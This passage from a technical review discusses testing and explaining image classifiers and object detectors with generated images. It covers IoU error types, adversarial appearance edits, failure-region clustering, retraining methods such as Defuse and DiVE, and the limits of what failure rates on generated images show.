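| Shift | Area inside both | Area inside at least one | IoU | Result |
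|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.60 | Correct detection |
| 20 pixels | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.33 | Misplaced box |
| 36 pixels | 400 | 7,600 | 0.05 | False detection |

The limits here are 0.50 and 0.10, as in Adeniji et al. (2026), who sorted the errors of a malaria detector in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. With these limits, the main errors are:

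- **Missed object:** no box of the right class overlaps the object by at least 0.50.
- **False detection:** a box overlaps every real object by less than 0.10.
- **Wrong class:** a box overlaps an object by at least 0.50 but has the wrong class.
- **Misplaced box:** a box has the right class but overlaps the object by only 0.10 to 0.50.

One mistake can fall under two of these headings. If the only box for a pedestrian is 20 pixels off, the box is misplaced and the pedestrian also counts as missed. *TIDE* (2020), the toolbox that Adeniji et al. used, avoids counting the mistake twice by calling an object "missed" only if no misplaced or misclassified box accounts for it. *TIDE* also points out that how much position matters depends on the task. A doctor can correct a badly placed box around a tumour, but a robot needs an accurate box to grasp an object.

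Average precision (AP) is the usual summary of a detector's performance. The tester gradually lowers the confidence threshold and, at each step, records precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over the classes. Both run from 0 to 100.

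For a detector, a counter-exemplar is an edited scene in which the output for one object changes. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian whose coat has been changed to the same grey as the wall behind, or label a signpost "pedestrian" after it is made slightly thicker. These are true failures if people still see a pedestrian in the first scene and a signpost in the second. The result also depends on the score threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a small drop in a pedestrian's score, from 0.52 to 0.48, can remove the pedestrian from the output.

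Generated scenes are harder to label than generated digits because the label must list every object. If the decoder adds a parked car that is missing from the tester's list, the test will count a correct detection of that car as a false positive.

### Why one latent vector is not enough

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCTET* that most generative models are designed for images of a single centred object. The latent spaces of these models don't separate one object from another, so a step along one coordinate might darken the sky, move two cars and remove a pedestrian. If the detector then stops reporting the pedestrian, its output is correct.

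A VAE can lose small objects, just as it loses fine details. A distant pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels covers only 0.2% of a 512-by-256 image but may be the most important object in the scene for a driving system.

Testers therefore usually change one part of a scene and keep the rest. They can cut out an object and regenerate it, have a diffusion model fill a masked area (inpainting), or use a generator with a separate latent vector for each object. Each method can damage the image, so testers need a control edit that should not affect the detector's output. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) provides one by replacing an object with a regenerated version of itself. The replacement made a 3D detector only slightly less accurate on the replaced objects, and in the published examples the boxes around the other objects stayed in place.

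### Changing an object's appearance until the detector errs

*Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) searches for errors by changing an object's appearance while keeping its shape. Its generator has two encoders. One divides the object into parts and records which pixels belong to each, and the other produces an appearance vector for each part. A decoder can then combine the shape of one cow with the colours and textures of another. The generator learned to do this by reconstructing objects and transferring appearances within a class, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

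The search works as follows:

1. Remove the chosen object from a photograph and fill the gap with background.
2. Pick several real objects of the same class as templates and encode their appearance.
3. Give each part of the chosen object a weighted average of the templates' vectors for that part.
4. Decode the object, paste it into the photograph and run the detector.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the detector's loss, and repeat for 10 steps.

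The loss in step 5 is:

λ · (loss for failing to report an object) + (1 − λ) · (loss for the wrong class)

A high λ steers the search towards missed objects, and a low λ steers it towards wrong classes. Shetty and colleagues left out the loss for box position because it often made the search unstable, so the method doesn't search for misplaced boxes.

The averages in step 3 are meant to keep the object in its true class. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so if a coordinate is 0.2 for one cow and 0.8 for another, its value in their mixture lies between the two. Each part has its own weights, so the head can come mostly from one cow and the body mostly from another. But an average of real cows may not decode into a cow, so Shetty and colleagues had three people judge each of 250 edited objects. The majority accepted the original class in 93% of cases, compared with 99% for real objects.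 The judges rated most of the edited objects as unusual examples of their class.

This result is better than most latent searches achieve with classifiers, but the task was easier. The judges saw a box around the object and only had to say whether the named class was right, while the detector had to find the object first. If the 250 objects included some that the detector still recognised, the share of correct labels among its errors may be below 93%.

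The tested model was YOLOv3, a fast and popular detector. Its mAP, at an overlap of 0.50, fell with each addition to the search:

| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 81.2 |
| One object, appearance changed | 62.4 |
| One object, appearance and position changed | 59.5 |
| Two objects, appearance and position changed | 46.5 |

The last figure is 43% below the first. The paper reports a 57% drop, but 57% is the share of the first figure that remained. A pixel attack inside one object's box that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 lowered mAP to 58.7, about the same as the search reached with one object.

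These figures overstate the effect of the search alone, because the starting score of 81.2 comes from real photographs and the drop includes any damage from removing and redrawing the object. The detector was also trained on these photographs. It scored only 46.1 on unedited COCO test images, so the drop on new photographs could be quite different.

The edits also affected objects that the search hadn't changed. Confidence fell for 75% of the objects whose appearance was edited and for 59% of the other objects in the same images. Changes with no consistent direction would lower about half the scores, so only part of the 59% reflects a real effect. In one example where an object partly covered another, the detector still found a person but missed a dog. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) had found that inserting an object close to existing ones, without overlapping them,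 was likely to cause errors.

Shetty and colleagues describe three other ways the search fooled the detector. It blended objects, such as a frisbee and a fire hydrant, into the background. It changed a colour or texture that the detector relied on too heavily, so that the detector labelled a cow a horse. It also exploited the surroundings, for instance by turning a dog near a flock of sheep white, so that the detector labelled it a sheep. The dog is the clearest failure because people can still recognise it, whereas they might also miss a well-camouflaged hydrant.

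To see whether the edited images were useful for training, Shetty and colleagues used them to further train the detector's last layers, then tested it on real photographs. These included VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, and UnRel, which shows objects in unusual situations.

| Training | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| More training on real images | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
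| With edits not limited to template averages | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| With template averages, one object | 46.5 | 67.1 | 39.2 |
| With template averages, two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |

The gains are small but consistent, and largest on the unusual photographs. Edits that were not limited by template averages made the detector worse (third row), which supports using the averages. AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen changes to whole images, did almost as well as the best edits (47.0, 67.6 and 40.4). Combining AutoAugment with the edits to two objects gave 47.8, 68.1 and 41.5.

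The method worked less well on BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes with only ten classes. These classes are so different that changing the predicted class required drastic, unrealistic edits. Setting λ to 1, which limited the search to making the detector miss objects, gave more realistic images.

### A latent space divided into objects

OCTET, the program by Zemni and colleagues, can also move, add and remove objects. It builds on BlobGAN, a GAN that lays out a scene as a set of ellipses, or blobs, and then turns the layout into an image. Zemni and colleagues used 40 blobs, each with five numbers for its position, size, proportions and angle, and a separate vector for its style. During training, blobs come to represent cars, road and other parts of the scene without anyone labelling them.

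To edit a real photograph, OCTET first has to find its blobs. An encoder makes a rough estimate, and an optimisation improves it until the generated image resembles the photograph and produces similar activity inside the tested model. OCTET then changes the blobs to minimise:

loss for the requested decision + λ · Σₖ (change in layout of blob k + change in style of blob k)

Changes are measured as sums of absolute differences, which favours altering only a few blobs. A user can also restrict the search to one car, or to changes in style but not position.

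The tested model makes four yes-or-no predictions from an image of a street scene, on whether the car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene, OCTET changed the left-turn prediction by moving parked cars closer. In another, a search restricted to the car in front changed the stop prediction by moving that car closer and making its brake lights clearer. Adding a different vehicle with its brake lights on had the same effect, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

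They also tested whether such images help people understand a model. They trained a "turn right" classifier with a deliberate fault, so that cars on the left could also affect its answer. Twenty people saw scenes with the model's answers and OCTET's edited versions, and another 20 saw the same scenes and answers without the edits. Both groups then predicted the model's answers for new scenes. The group that saw the edits was right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group. When asked what they had learned about the model, 65% of the first group and nobody in the second used the word "left", which the researchers counted as finding the fault. The study was small, but it had a control group, which the skin-lesion survey by Metta and colleagues lacked.

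OCTET explains a model's decisions, which is different from testing a detector. If the car in front moves closer and the model's answer changes to "stop", the change may be correct. A detector should still find the car in its new position, so missing it would be an error. The decision model returns no boxes, and its answer can be correct even if it overlooks a car that doesn't affect the decision. A tester could replace the decision loss with a detector's loss, much as Zemni and colleagues did for a model that marks the drivable part of a road. But OCTET's blobs are only rough ellipses, so someone would still have to draw the correct boxes.

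A related limitation of testing a complete driving system is that a failure may not show which part caused it. *AutoMT* (2025) adds road users or signs to real driving images and checks, for instance, whether the system slows down. If it doesn't, the detector may have missed the new object, or a later part of the system may have ignored it.

### Recent tests with generated scenes

There is much less evidence about detectors than about classifiers. Maryam and colleagues compared generators for testing classifiers, using the same search for each, but the detector studies differ in their generators, scenes and kinds of edit, so their error rates can't be compared. Among the detector studies, only Shetty and colleagues both searched for detector errors and surveyed whether people still saw the original class. Weissl and colleagues also ran HyNeA against a detector, but on only 50 driving images,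 and their human judges saw none of these images.

A tester can avoid changing an object's label by regenerating only its surroundings. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to draw fog, snow or glare around an unchanged car, truck or drone. Gradients from the detector steer the generation towards errors, but only 6.58% of the images caused one. Misses are convincing as long as the new surroundings don't hide the object, but false detections need checking because some backgrounds contained unnatural objects. Zarei and colleagues argue that the images that caused errors are not especially unrealistic, since they resembled the original photograph about as closely as the other generated images did. That resemblance is weak evidence of realism, because a convincing snow scene should look very different from a photograph taken in sunshine.

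In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) chose the position, angle, size and colour of two cars and had a diffusion model draw the rest. They generated 1,200 such scenes in nine versions each to separate errors caused by the arrangement from errors specific to a single image. In one example, hiding slightly more of a blue car reduced a small detector's score for it from 32% to 0%. Ordinary inpainting often made the cars larger, so they combined it with a second network that follows the outline of the road. Without this correction, a detector could draw an accurate box around the enlarged car and still fail the overlap test.

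The most detailed recent results come from Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a written prompt describes. The researchers took 179 street photographs with a labelled obstacle and used Stable Diffusion to replace each obstacle, in turn, with 20 strange objects based on random combinations of nouns. They removed failed images by hand, leaving 3,539. The table gives the share of objects missed at a confidence threshold of 0.1, calculated from the paper's counts.

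| Detector | "object": real | "object": generated | "object on the street": real | "object on the street": generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| OmDet | 15% | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| MDETR | 21% | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 88% | 89% | 26% | 49% |

The wording of the prompt could affect detection more than whether the object was real or generated. Generated objects were usually harder to find, but Faster R-CNN, an older detector that takes no prompt, missed 79% of the real objects and only 38% of the generated ones.

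The counts of false detections are much less useful because the researchers labelled only one object in each photograph, so a correct box around a parked car would count as false. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO produced 1,888 false detections in the 179 real photographs, more than ten per image.

Box position causes a similar problem. With a required overlap of 0.50, Grounding DINO's precision-recall score was almost the same for real and generated objects (0.65 and 0.66). When average precision (AP) was calculated over stricter limits up to 0.95, it fell from 55% for real objects to 20% for generated ones. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the generated objects weren't realistic enough, but the labels may also be inaccurate, because a diffusion model doesn't always fill the area it is given. In another of their datasets, the generated objects were often smaller than their labelled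 boxes, and the researchers lowered the required overlap to 0.1. At that limit, a box shifted 30 pixels sideways from a 40-pixel-wide pedestrian would count as correct.

Location seemed to affect misses more than the kind of object did. The number of misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between four generated datasets with different objects, and at 0.44 to 0.61 between these and the real photographs. Mütze and colleagues then generated 2,000 versions of each selected scene, with objects at random places on the road. The misses formed clusters, even when the object was always a robot. The clusters' positions varied with the scene, detector and prompt. Some clusters may be places where the diffusion model generates objects poorly.

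Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated complete scenes in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, using Google's text-to-image model Imagen 3 to make 5,453 aerial images of nine kinds of landscape. They tested three vehicle detectors, each trained separately on three real datasets. Each of the nine trained versions scored more than one point below its own average on urban scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes.

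The researchers then added real photographs of the weak landscapes to the training data. AP rose by 0.9 to 13.4 points, and with one dataset these photographs helped more than the same number of unrelated ones. But they measured these gains on the generated images, so the results don't show that the detectors improved on real ones.

The labelling may also have raised the detector's score. Two AI models proposed boxes for both the generated images and the added photographs, and a person accepted or rejected each box. The person accepted only 58.5% of the boxes for the generated images, and could not add a vehicle that both models had missed. Training on photographs labelled this way could teach a detector to overlook the same kinds of vehicles, which would raise its score on the generated images without making it better at finding vehicles.

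## From single errors to failure regions and causes

A search can return thousands of misclassified images, far more than a developer can investigate one at a time. Many of them will share features such as thin strokes or a bright background. A failure region is a group of true or suspected failures that lie close together in the latent space and share such visible features. It gives the developer one problem to investigate instead of hundreds, but the developer needs further tests to find out which of the shared features the tested model reacts to.

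### Why a latent space permits grouping

Pixel distance is a poor basis for grouping errors. Two 50 km/h signs against a bright sky can differ at almost every pixel if one is slightly larger than the other. A VAE tends to give such images similar latent vectors, and these have few coordinates, which makes clustering easier. Speth and colleagues argue that pixel attacks can't be grouped this way because they come with no short description of the image. A tester could produce a description by running the attacked image through an encoder, but the encoder would probably discard most of the faint noise that caused the error. Clustering would then group images mainly by how similar their seeds look and reveal little about the errors.

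Errors can't be grouped into regions in some latent spaces. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* plots the starting noise of a diffusion model for the prompt "a photo of a cat". The noise vectors whose images fooled a detector of AI-generated images were scattered among the random ones and formed no clusters.

The tester can then group the images in another space. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary test photographs with a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. The researchers compute an embedding for each photograph and subtract the average embedding of its class, so that the groups reflect the surroundings more than the main object. They then cluster the results and have a second model describe ten images from each cluster in five words. On photographs of dogs, the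 method picked out disturbances the researchers had added, including blur, snow and black bars. On military vehicles, the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The clusters contain correctly classified images as well as errors, so a tester can see whether the model under test does worse in one cluster than in another, which would be impossible if the clusters contained only failures.

### A planted fault in a traffic-sign classifier

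Speth and colleagues clustered the suspected failures from their gradient search by the 16 latent coordinates of each image. They kept only images for which the tested model gave the requested class a low probability. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in regions denser than their surroundings. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves isolated points out. A person can then decode the centre of each cluster to see what its images have in common.

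To check the method, they trained a classifier with a known fault. They summed the brightness of a 12-pixel-wide frame around the edge of each training image and gave wrong labels to images with bright frames. The probability of a wrong label rose from 0 at a threshold to 1 at 2,000 units above it. For the classifier they used for clustering, 10% of the training images exceeded the threshold. Its test accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 89.1% for the original classifier, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

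They also needed a way to recognise the fault among the clusters. They decoded random latent vectors, kept the images with bright frames and averaged their vectors to get a reference point r. The distance from a cluster with centre c to this point is the largest difference in any single coordinate:

d = maxⱼ |cⱼ − rⱼ|

For the "No Passing" sign, the original classifier had three clusters of failures, all more than 1.09 from the reference point. The faulty classifier had a cluster of 385 images only 0.41 from that point, and the cluster's centre decoded into a sign with bright surroundings.

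The clustering found the planted fault, but this was an easy case. Speth and colleagues present the cluster result for only one of the 43 sign classes, although they report similar results for digits, where they mislabelled images with thick strokes. They chose brightness and thickness because their VAEs encoded both properties and because similar clusters were already visible in the original classifiers. If the fault had involved a small sticker that the decoder can't draw, no cluster could have revealed it. Also, only someone who already knows the fault can calculate the distance of 0.41. Anyone else would have to look at the decoded centres and guess what the fault was.

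A cluster can also form because the decoder often produces a certain kind of image. For another faulty classifier, with a lower brightness threshold, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "No Passing" images matched the fault, and the search raised this to about 1,200. Bright frames would be common among the failures even if brightness had no effect, so a tester should compare the failure rate inside a region with the rate outside it.

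### Ranking pairs of classes

A simpler way to group errors is by the two classes involved. Kang and colleagues ranked pairs of digits by SINVAD's class escape rate, based on 1,000 attempts per pair. Pairs differed much more clearly than in the table of ordinary test errors, where a good classifier makes few errors on any pair.

The ranking partly reflects how similar the digits look. Turning a 4 into a 9 is easy for a decoder, so a high rate for that pair is no sign of a fault. In their experiment with mixed-up training labels, Kang and colleagues therefore measured the rise in the escape rate:

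detection rate = escape rate with mixed labels − escape rate with clean labels

The experiment compared the model with a classifier trained on clean labels. A developer who suspects mislabelled data usually has no such classifier, but could compare the model with an earlier version or look for pairs of classes that have a high rate although they look nothing alike. The rate also doesn't show which 6s the classifier confuses with 7s, so the tester still has to look at the images.

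### Defuse: from regions to retraining

Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, go from finding errors to correcting them. They define a misclassification region as a ball in the latent space, with centre z′ and radius ε, in which the tested model gets more than a share ρ of the images wrong:

errors in the ball / all images in the ball > ρ

This definition allows a region to contain some correctly classified images. One region for digits consists of thin 6s that the classifier labels as 1s. For traffic signs, the method found 50 km/h signs that the classifier labels as 80 km/h.

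Their program works like this:

1. Encode every training image and add a little random noise to the latent vector, 500 times per image for digits.
2. Decode the vectors and keep the images to which the tested model gives a different class from the training label.
3. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to the latent vectors of these images. The fitting method chooses the number of distributions, up to 100, and the program drops those with a weight below 1%.
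4. Draw ten new images from each distribution and have five people label each image.
5. Accept the cluster as a misclassification region if the majority label differs from the tested model's prediction for more than half of the labelled images.
6. Give all images from the region the most common label, and train the classifier further on 256 of them together with the original training data.

The noise in step 1 comes from a beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. With the settings for digits, nearly all fall between 0.4 and 0.6. As printed, the algorithm therefore moves every coordinate up by about half a unit and explores only one direction from each image. The program may subtract the average from the noise first, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

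Labelling takes little human effort because people judge whole regions. For digits, step 3 left 44 clusters, so people had to look at 440 images. They confirmed 19 clusters as failure regions, which supplied 4,864 labelled training images. In each of the other 25, the classifier was right about at least half of the images that people could label. Those 25 clusters were false alarms, even though the program had flagged every image in them as an apparent error.

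A workshop version of the paper by Slack, Kenthapadi and Rauschmayr reports accuracy before and after retraining. The test images for the regions are new samples from the same distributions.

| | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed regions | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy in the regions, before | 29.1% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| After retraining on single errors | 58.3% | 65.4% | not tested |
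| After retraining on regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on the real test set, before | 98.3% | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| After retraining on regions | 99.1% | 92.8% | 97.7% |

Retraining clearly corrected the errors in the regions, but it is less clear whether it corrected any outside them, because the images for retraining and testing came from the same clusters. For house numbers and signs, Slack and colleagues also reduced the variance of each cluster to a hundredth of its original value before drawing images, so that all of them would show the same class. The 99.9% therefore applies to images very close to the centre of each region. This also favours retraining on regions over retraining on single errors, which come from a wider area.

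Slack and colleagues describe the effect on the real test set as minor, but for traffic signs the error rate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or from about 82 to 145 errors on about 6,300 images. They had labelled the traffic-sign regions themselves because ordinary workers don't know all 43 signs.

People also agreed less about images inside the regions than about other apparent errors. On average, 78.9% chose the majority label for digits inside a region, compared with 87.2% for those outside. For house numbers, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. With five people labelling each image, 66.6% is only slightly above a three-to-two split, so some regions may contain images with no single correct label. Retraining on such images teaches the classifier to follow a narrow majority.

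### Looking past the obvious change

The images in a region usually share several features. The misread 50 km/h signs might all be dark, small and slightly blurred, but only one of these features may cause the error. To find out which, a tester has to change one feature and keep the others fixed.

Searching for the smallest change doesn't necessarily help. If a classifier detects smiles, the easiest way to make it output "not smiling" is to remove the smile. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such a counterfactual trivial because it alters the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. The paper's program, DiVE, searches for other changes that affect the output. If darkening the hair makes the classifier miss a smile, the classifier relies on hair color, a spurious feature that was correlated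 with smiling in the training data but has nothing to do with it.

DiVE uses a VAE trained to put separate properties into separate coordinates. It searches for several latent changes at once by minimising a weighted sum of three terms:

loss for the requested output + size of the changes + similarity between the changes

The last term keeps DiVE from finding the same explanation several times. To get past the trivial ones, DiVE estimates how strongly each coordinate zⱼ influences the tested model, using the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information:

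Fⱼⱼ = average of (∂ log p(y | z) / ∂zⱼ)²

Here p(y | z) is the probability that the tested model assigns to output y for the decoded image. Suppose that z₁ controls the mouth and z₂ the hair colour, and that the probability of "smiling" is 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) with u = 3z₁ + z₂. The influence of z₁ is then nine times that of z₂. From the point (0.5, 0), where u is 1.5, the shortest step to the boundary is (−0.45, −0.15), which mostly changes the mouth. If z₁ stays fixed, z₂ has to fall by 1.5 to reach the boundary, which changes the hair colour but leaves the smile in place.

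DiVE sorts the coordinates by influence, divides them into groups and lets each explanation change only one group. A refined version uses the whole matrix to put coordinates that affect the output together into the same group. Rodríguez and colleagues counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if the tested model's output changed while a second network, trained on many more faces, still saw the original attribute. For a classifier of young faces, these were the shares:

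| Method | Non-trivial counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method | 5.12% |
| xGEM+, an earlier gradient search with an ordinary VAE | 18.56% |
| The same search with DiVE's type of VAE | 34.62% |
| DiVE without Fisher information | 43.51% |
| DiVE, coordinates sorted by influence | 42.99% |
| DiVE, coordinates grouped by joint influence | 51.07% |

Separating the coordinates better nearly doubled the share for the older search. Sorting by influence made no difference here, but grouping by joint influence added about eight percentage points.

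DiVE assumes that the most influential coordinates belong to the attribute the classifier should detect. In a badly biased classifier, the spurious feature may be the most influential, and DiVE would then group it with the changes its users expect to be trivial.

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on a smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. When DiVE changed the output to "smiling", 22% of the faces also changed gender, compared with 10% for an unbiased classifier. The higher rate correctly identifies the biased classifier, but the researchers' own measurement of the bias was 75%, so a tester who relied on DiVE's figure would have greatly underestimated the bias.

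### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

DiVE explains single images. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, calculate two scores for an attribute over a whole set of images:

necessity = P(output becomes negative if the attribute is removed | attribute present, output positive)

sufficiency = P(output becomes positive if the attribute is added | attribute absent, output negative)

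Suppose a classifier gives a positive output for 50 faces with heavy make-up, and removing the make-up changes 20 of these outputs. The necessity of make-up is then 20 / 50 = 0.4. If adding make-up changes the output for 60 of 80 faces without it, its sufficiency is 60 / 80 = 0.75. The two scores can differ widely because an attribute that is enough to produce an output may be unnecessary if several others would also produce it.

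Alipour and colleagues applied this to a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They generated 200 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic portraits, and trained a separate network to shift a latent vector so that a chosen attribute changes. Among the six attributes they scored, increasing youth or make-up was the most sufficient to turn "not attractive" into "attractive". For a face to stay "attractive", it was most necessary that baldness and moustaches not increase. As a check, they scored a logistic model with known weights, and the scores largely agreed with those weights.

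The formulas require that only one attribute changes. Alipour and colleagues assume that the six attributes are independent, but they note that other attributes often change along with the intended one and concede that the method doesn't separate the effects. If the shift towards heavy make-up also makes a face look younger, part of the make-up score is due to the younger appearance. The logistic model would hardly reveal this, because changing two attributes that both raise the output still gives the right order.

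### Changing one latent feature at a time

Detect, a program that Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) introduce in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, changes a single number inside a StyleGAN generator. The generator has 9,088 such numbers, called channels, and many control one visible property, such as the height of the eyebrows. For each generated image, Detect does the following:

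1. Use gradients to find the channels to which the tested model is most sensitive, and keep 5 to 15 from each layer of the generator.
2. Change each of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the model's score for its current class.
3. Keep the channels for which the score falls by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model the original image, the changed image and a map of the differences, and ask whether the change concerns the task. A majority vote over several images decides.

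If the change is unrelated to the task, Detect marks the feature as spurious. If the change is related, Detect adjusts the size of the change until the image lies at the decision boundary, and the vision-language model labels the result. Detect also names features automatically, for example "eyebrows", whereas "feature 7" in ABELE's rules has no meaning until someone decodes it.

Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors with almost the same test accuracy, a ResNet-50 (99.70%) and a vision transformer (99.17%). The share of influential channels that concerned the task was 0.65 for the ResNet and 0.41 for the transformer. The gap is wider when counted by images, with 329 of 415 influential changes (79%) concerning the task for the ResNet and 55 of 168 (33%) for the transformer. The transformer reacted to lighting and the width of the face, and the ResNet to clothing, eyebrows and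 the style of the frames.

A spurious feature in this sense may not cause any errors, because a score can fall by 40% and still be high enough for the right answer. The features Detect lists are therefore only possible causes of errors.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the ResNet on a mixture of 80% real and 20% generated images. Its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on new generated images near the boundary and stayed at 99.7% on real photographs. As with Defuse, the improvement appeared only on images from the generator that supplied the training examples. The vision-language model labelled both sets of generated images, so any consistent mistake it made would have counted as correct.

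They compared Detect with SpRAy, which makes a saliency map for each image and clusters the maps. Most of SpRAy's clusters highlighted the area around the eyes. The classifier could have relied on the glasses or the eyebrows, and a map of pixels can't distinguish the two. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and rare groups of images.

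### Entangled coordinates

All these methods work best in a disentangled latent space, where each coordinate controls one visible property. In an entangled space, changing a single coordinate might darken, shrink and blur a sign at the same time.

A generative model can't learn to avoid this from images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that for every disentangled model there is an entangled one that generates exactly the same images. A rotation shows why. Suppose z₁ controls brightness, z₂ controls size, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new coordinates:

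w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

w₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

These also follow a standard normal distribution, and a decoder that first converts them back into z₁ and z₂ produces the same images with the same probabilities. But raising w₁ by 1 raises both brightness and size by 0.71. The images give no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other, so any preference has to come from the model's design, from labels or from some regularity in the data.

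VAEs do often separate properties in practice. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) attributes this to a structure that the usual benchmark datasets happen to share. When the researchers altered the datasets to remove that structure, the separation became drastically worse. A VAE that separates brightness from size in one collection of traffic signs may therefore fail to do so in another.

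Entanglement affects failure regions less than it affects explanations. Rotating the latent space does not change the Euclidean distance between vectors, so images that were close together stay close. A region of thin 6s would still be a region, but a rule about a single coordinate, or a claim that one coordinate caused the error, would lose its meaning.

StyleGAN's channels are better separated than most latent coordinates, but not completely. Chen and colleagues cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for them, compared with 0.54 for another of StyleGAN's latent spaces. Their counts for the two glasses classifiers suggest that some entanglement remains. They selected 60 channels for the transformer but list 39 as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 must appear in both lists. For the ResNet, at least 10 of the 94 selected channels must appear in both. Either these channels changed different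 things in different faces, or the vision-language model judged similar changes differently.

The latent vector of a conditional VAE can also be entangled with the class, although it is supposed to hold only what the classes have in common, such as brightness, and leave the class to the label. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) tests for this in models that store class and style separately. On MNIST, the style vectors of all digits together closely followed a normal distribution. Those of each individual digit were on average 21 times further from it, so the style vectors also contained information about the class. When the researchers combined a label with a random style vector, the decoder often drew an 8, whichever digit they had requested. In a search like the one by Speth and colleagues, such images would count as failures and could form a dense cluster caused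 by the decoder rather than the tested model.

### Responses of the model and causes in the world

Even a perfectly disentangled edit supports only a limited causal claim. Kelly and colleagues treat the classifier itself as the causal system, with the pixels as causes and the predicted class as the effect. In one of their examples, a classifier misses a tumour in a brain scan, and their method calculates a small change to the scan that would make the classifier report a tumour. Anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the changed scan. The result shows how the classifier's output depends on the pixels, but changing the scan has no effect on whether the patient has a tumour.

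The same applies to a latent edit. Brightening the border of a traffic sign shows how the classifier responds to a bright border. A photograph of the same sign in stronger sunlight would also have harder shadows and less noise, and the classifier might respond differently. Predicting that photograph would require a model of light and cameras, which a decoder trained on unrelated photographs doesn't supply. Rodríguez and colleagues accept this limit for DiVE. They assume independent factors cause the image, and acknowledge that images alone can't in general reveal those factors.

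The feature that triggers an error is also different from the reason the model reacts to that feature. In the experiment with planted faults, the bright border triggered errors because of wrong training labels. Clustering found the border, but to find the wrong labels, a developer would have to check the training images that lie in the failure region.

Retraining can test a suspected cause more directly, provided that the final test uses real images. If a classifier stops making errors on real images once its training data no longer link a feature to a class, that is good evidence that the link caused the errors. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes CFKD, a method that generates counterfactual images, has a person or another model judge them, and retrains the classifier using those judgements. Delzer and Bender compared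 CFKD with four other ways to stop a classifier from using a spurious feature, on small datasets in which that feature almost always accompanied the correct class. CFKD improved generalization most consistently, although Bender had helped to develop it.

A developer can test some suspected triggers without a decoder. To test bright borders, for example, they can brighten the borders of real photographs and leave the sign unchanged. If the errors appear in these photographs too, entanglement can't explain them.

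## What a failure rate on generated images means

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images of traffic signs and the tested model misclassifies 150 of them. The tester could conclude that the model has a fault, or that it will misclassify 15% of the signs it meets in use. If there had been no errors, the tester might have concluded that the model is safe. Each conclusion needs different premises:

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
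|---|---|
| The model has a fault | At least one of the images is a true failure |
| The model fails at this rate in use | The images are as common in the test as in use, and every label is correct |
| The model is safe | The generator can produce every kind of image that matters, and the test would have found any serious weakness |

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* makes a similar distinction. Estimating the probability of failure requires knowing how likely each input is, but finding a single failure doesn't.

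### Whether generated failures recur in photographs

One true failure proves that the model has a fault, however unusual the image and however long the search took. But the fault may not matter in use. If the model reacted to a texture that only the decoder produces, no photograph would cause the same error. A tester can check for this by running the model on photographs that share the visible features of the generated failures.

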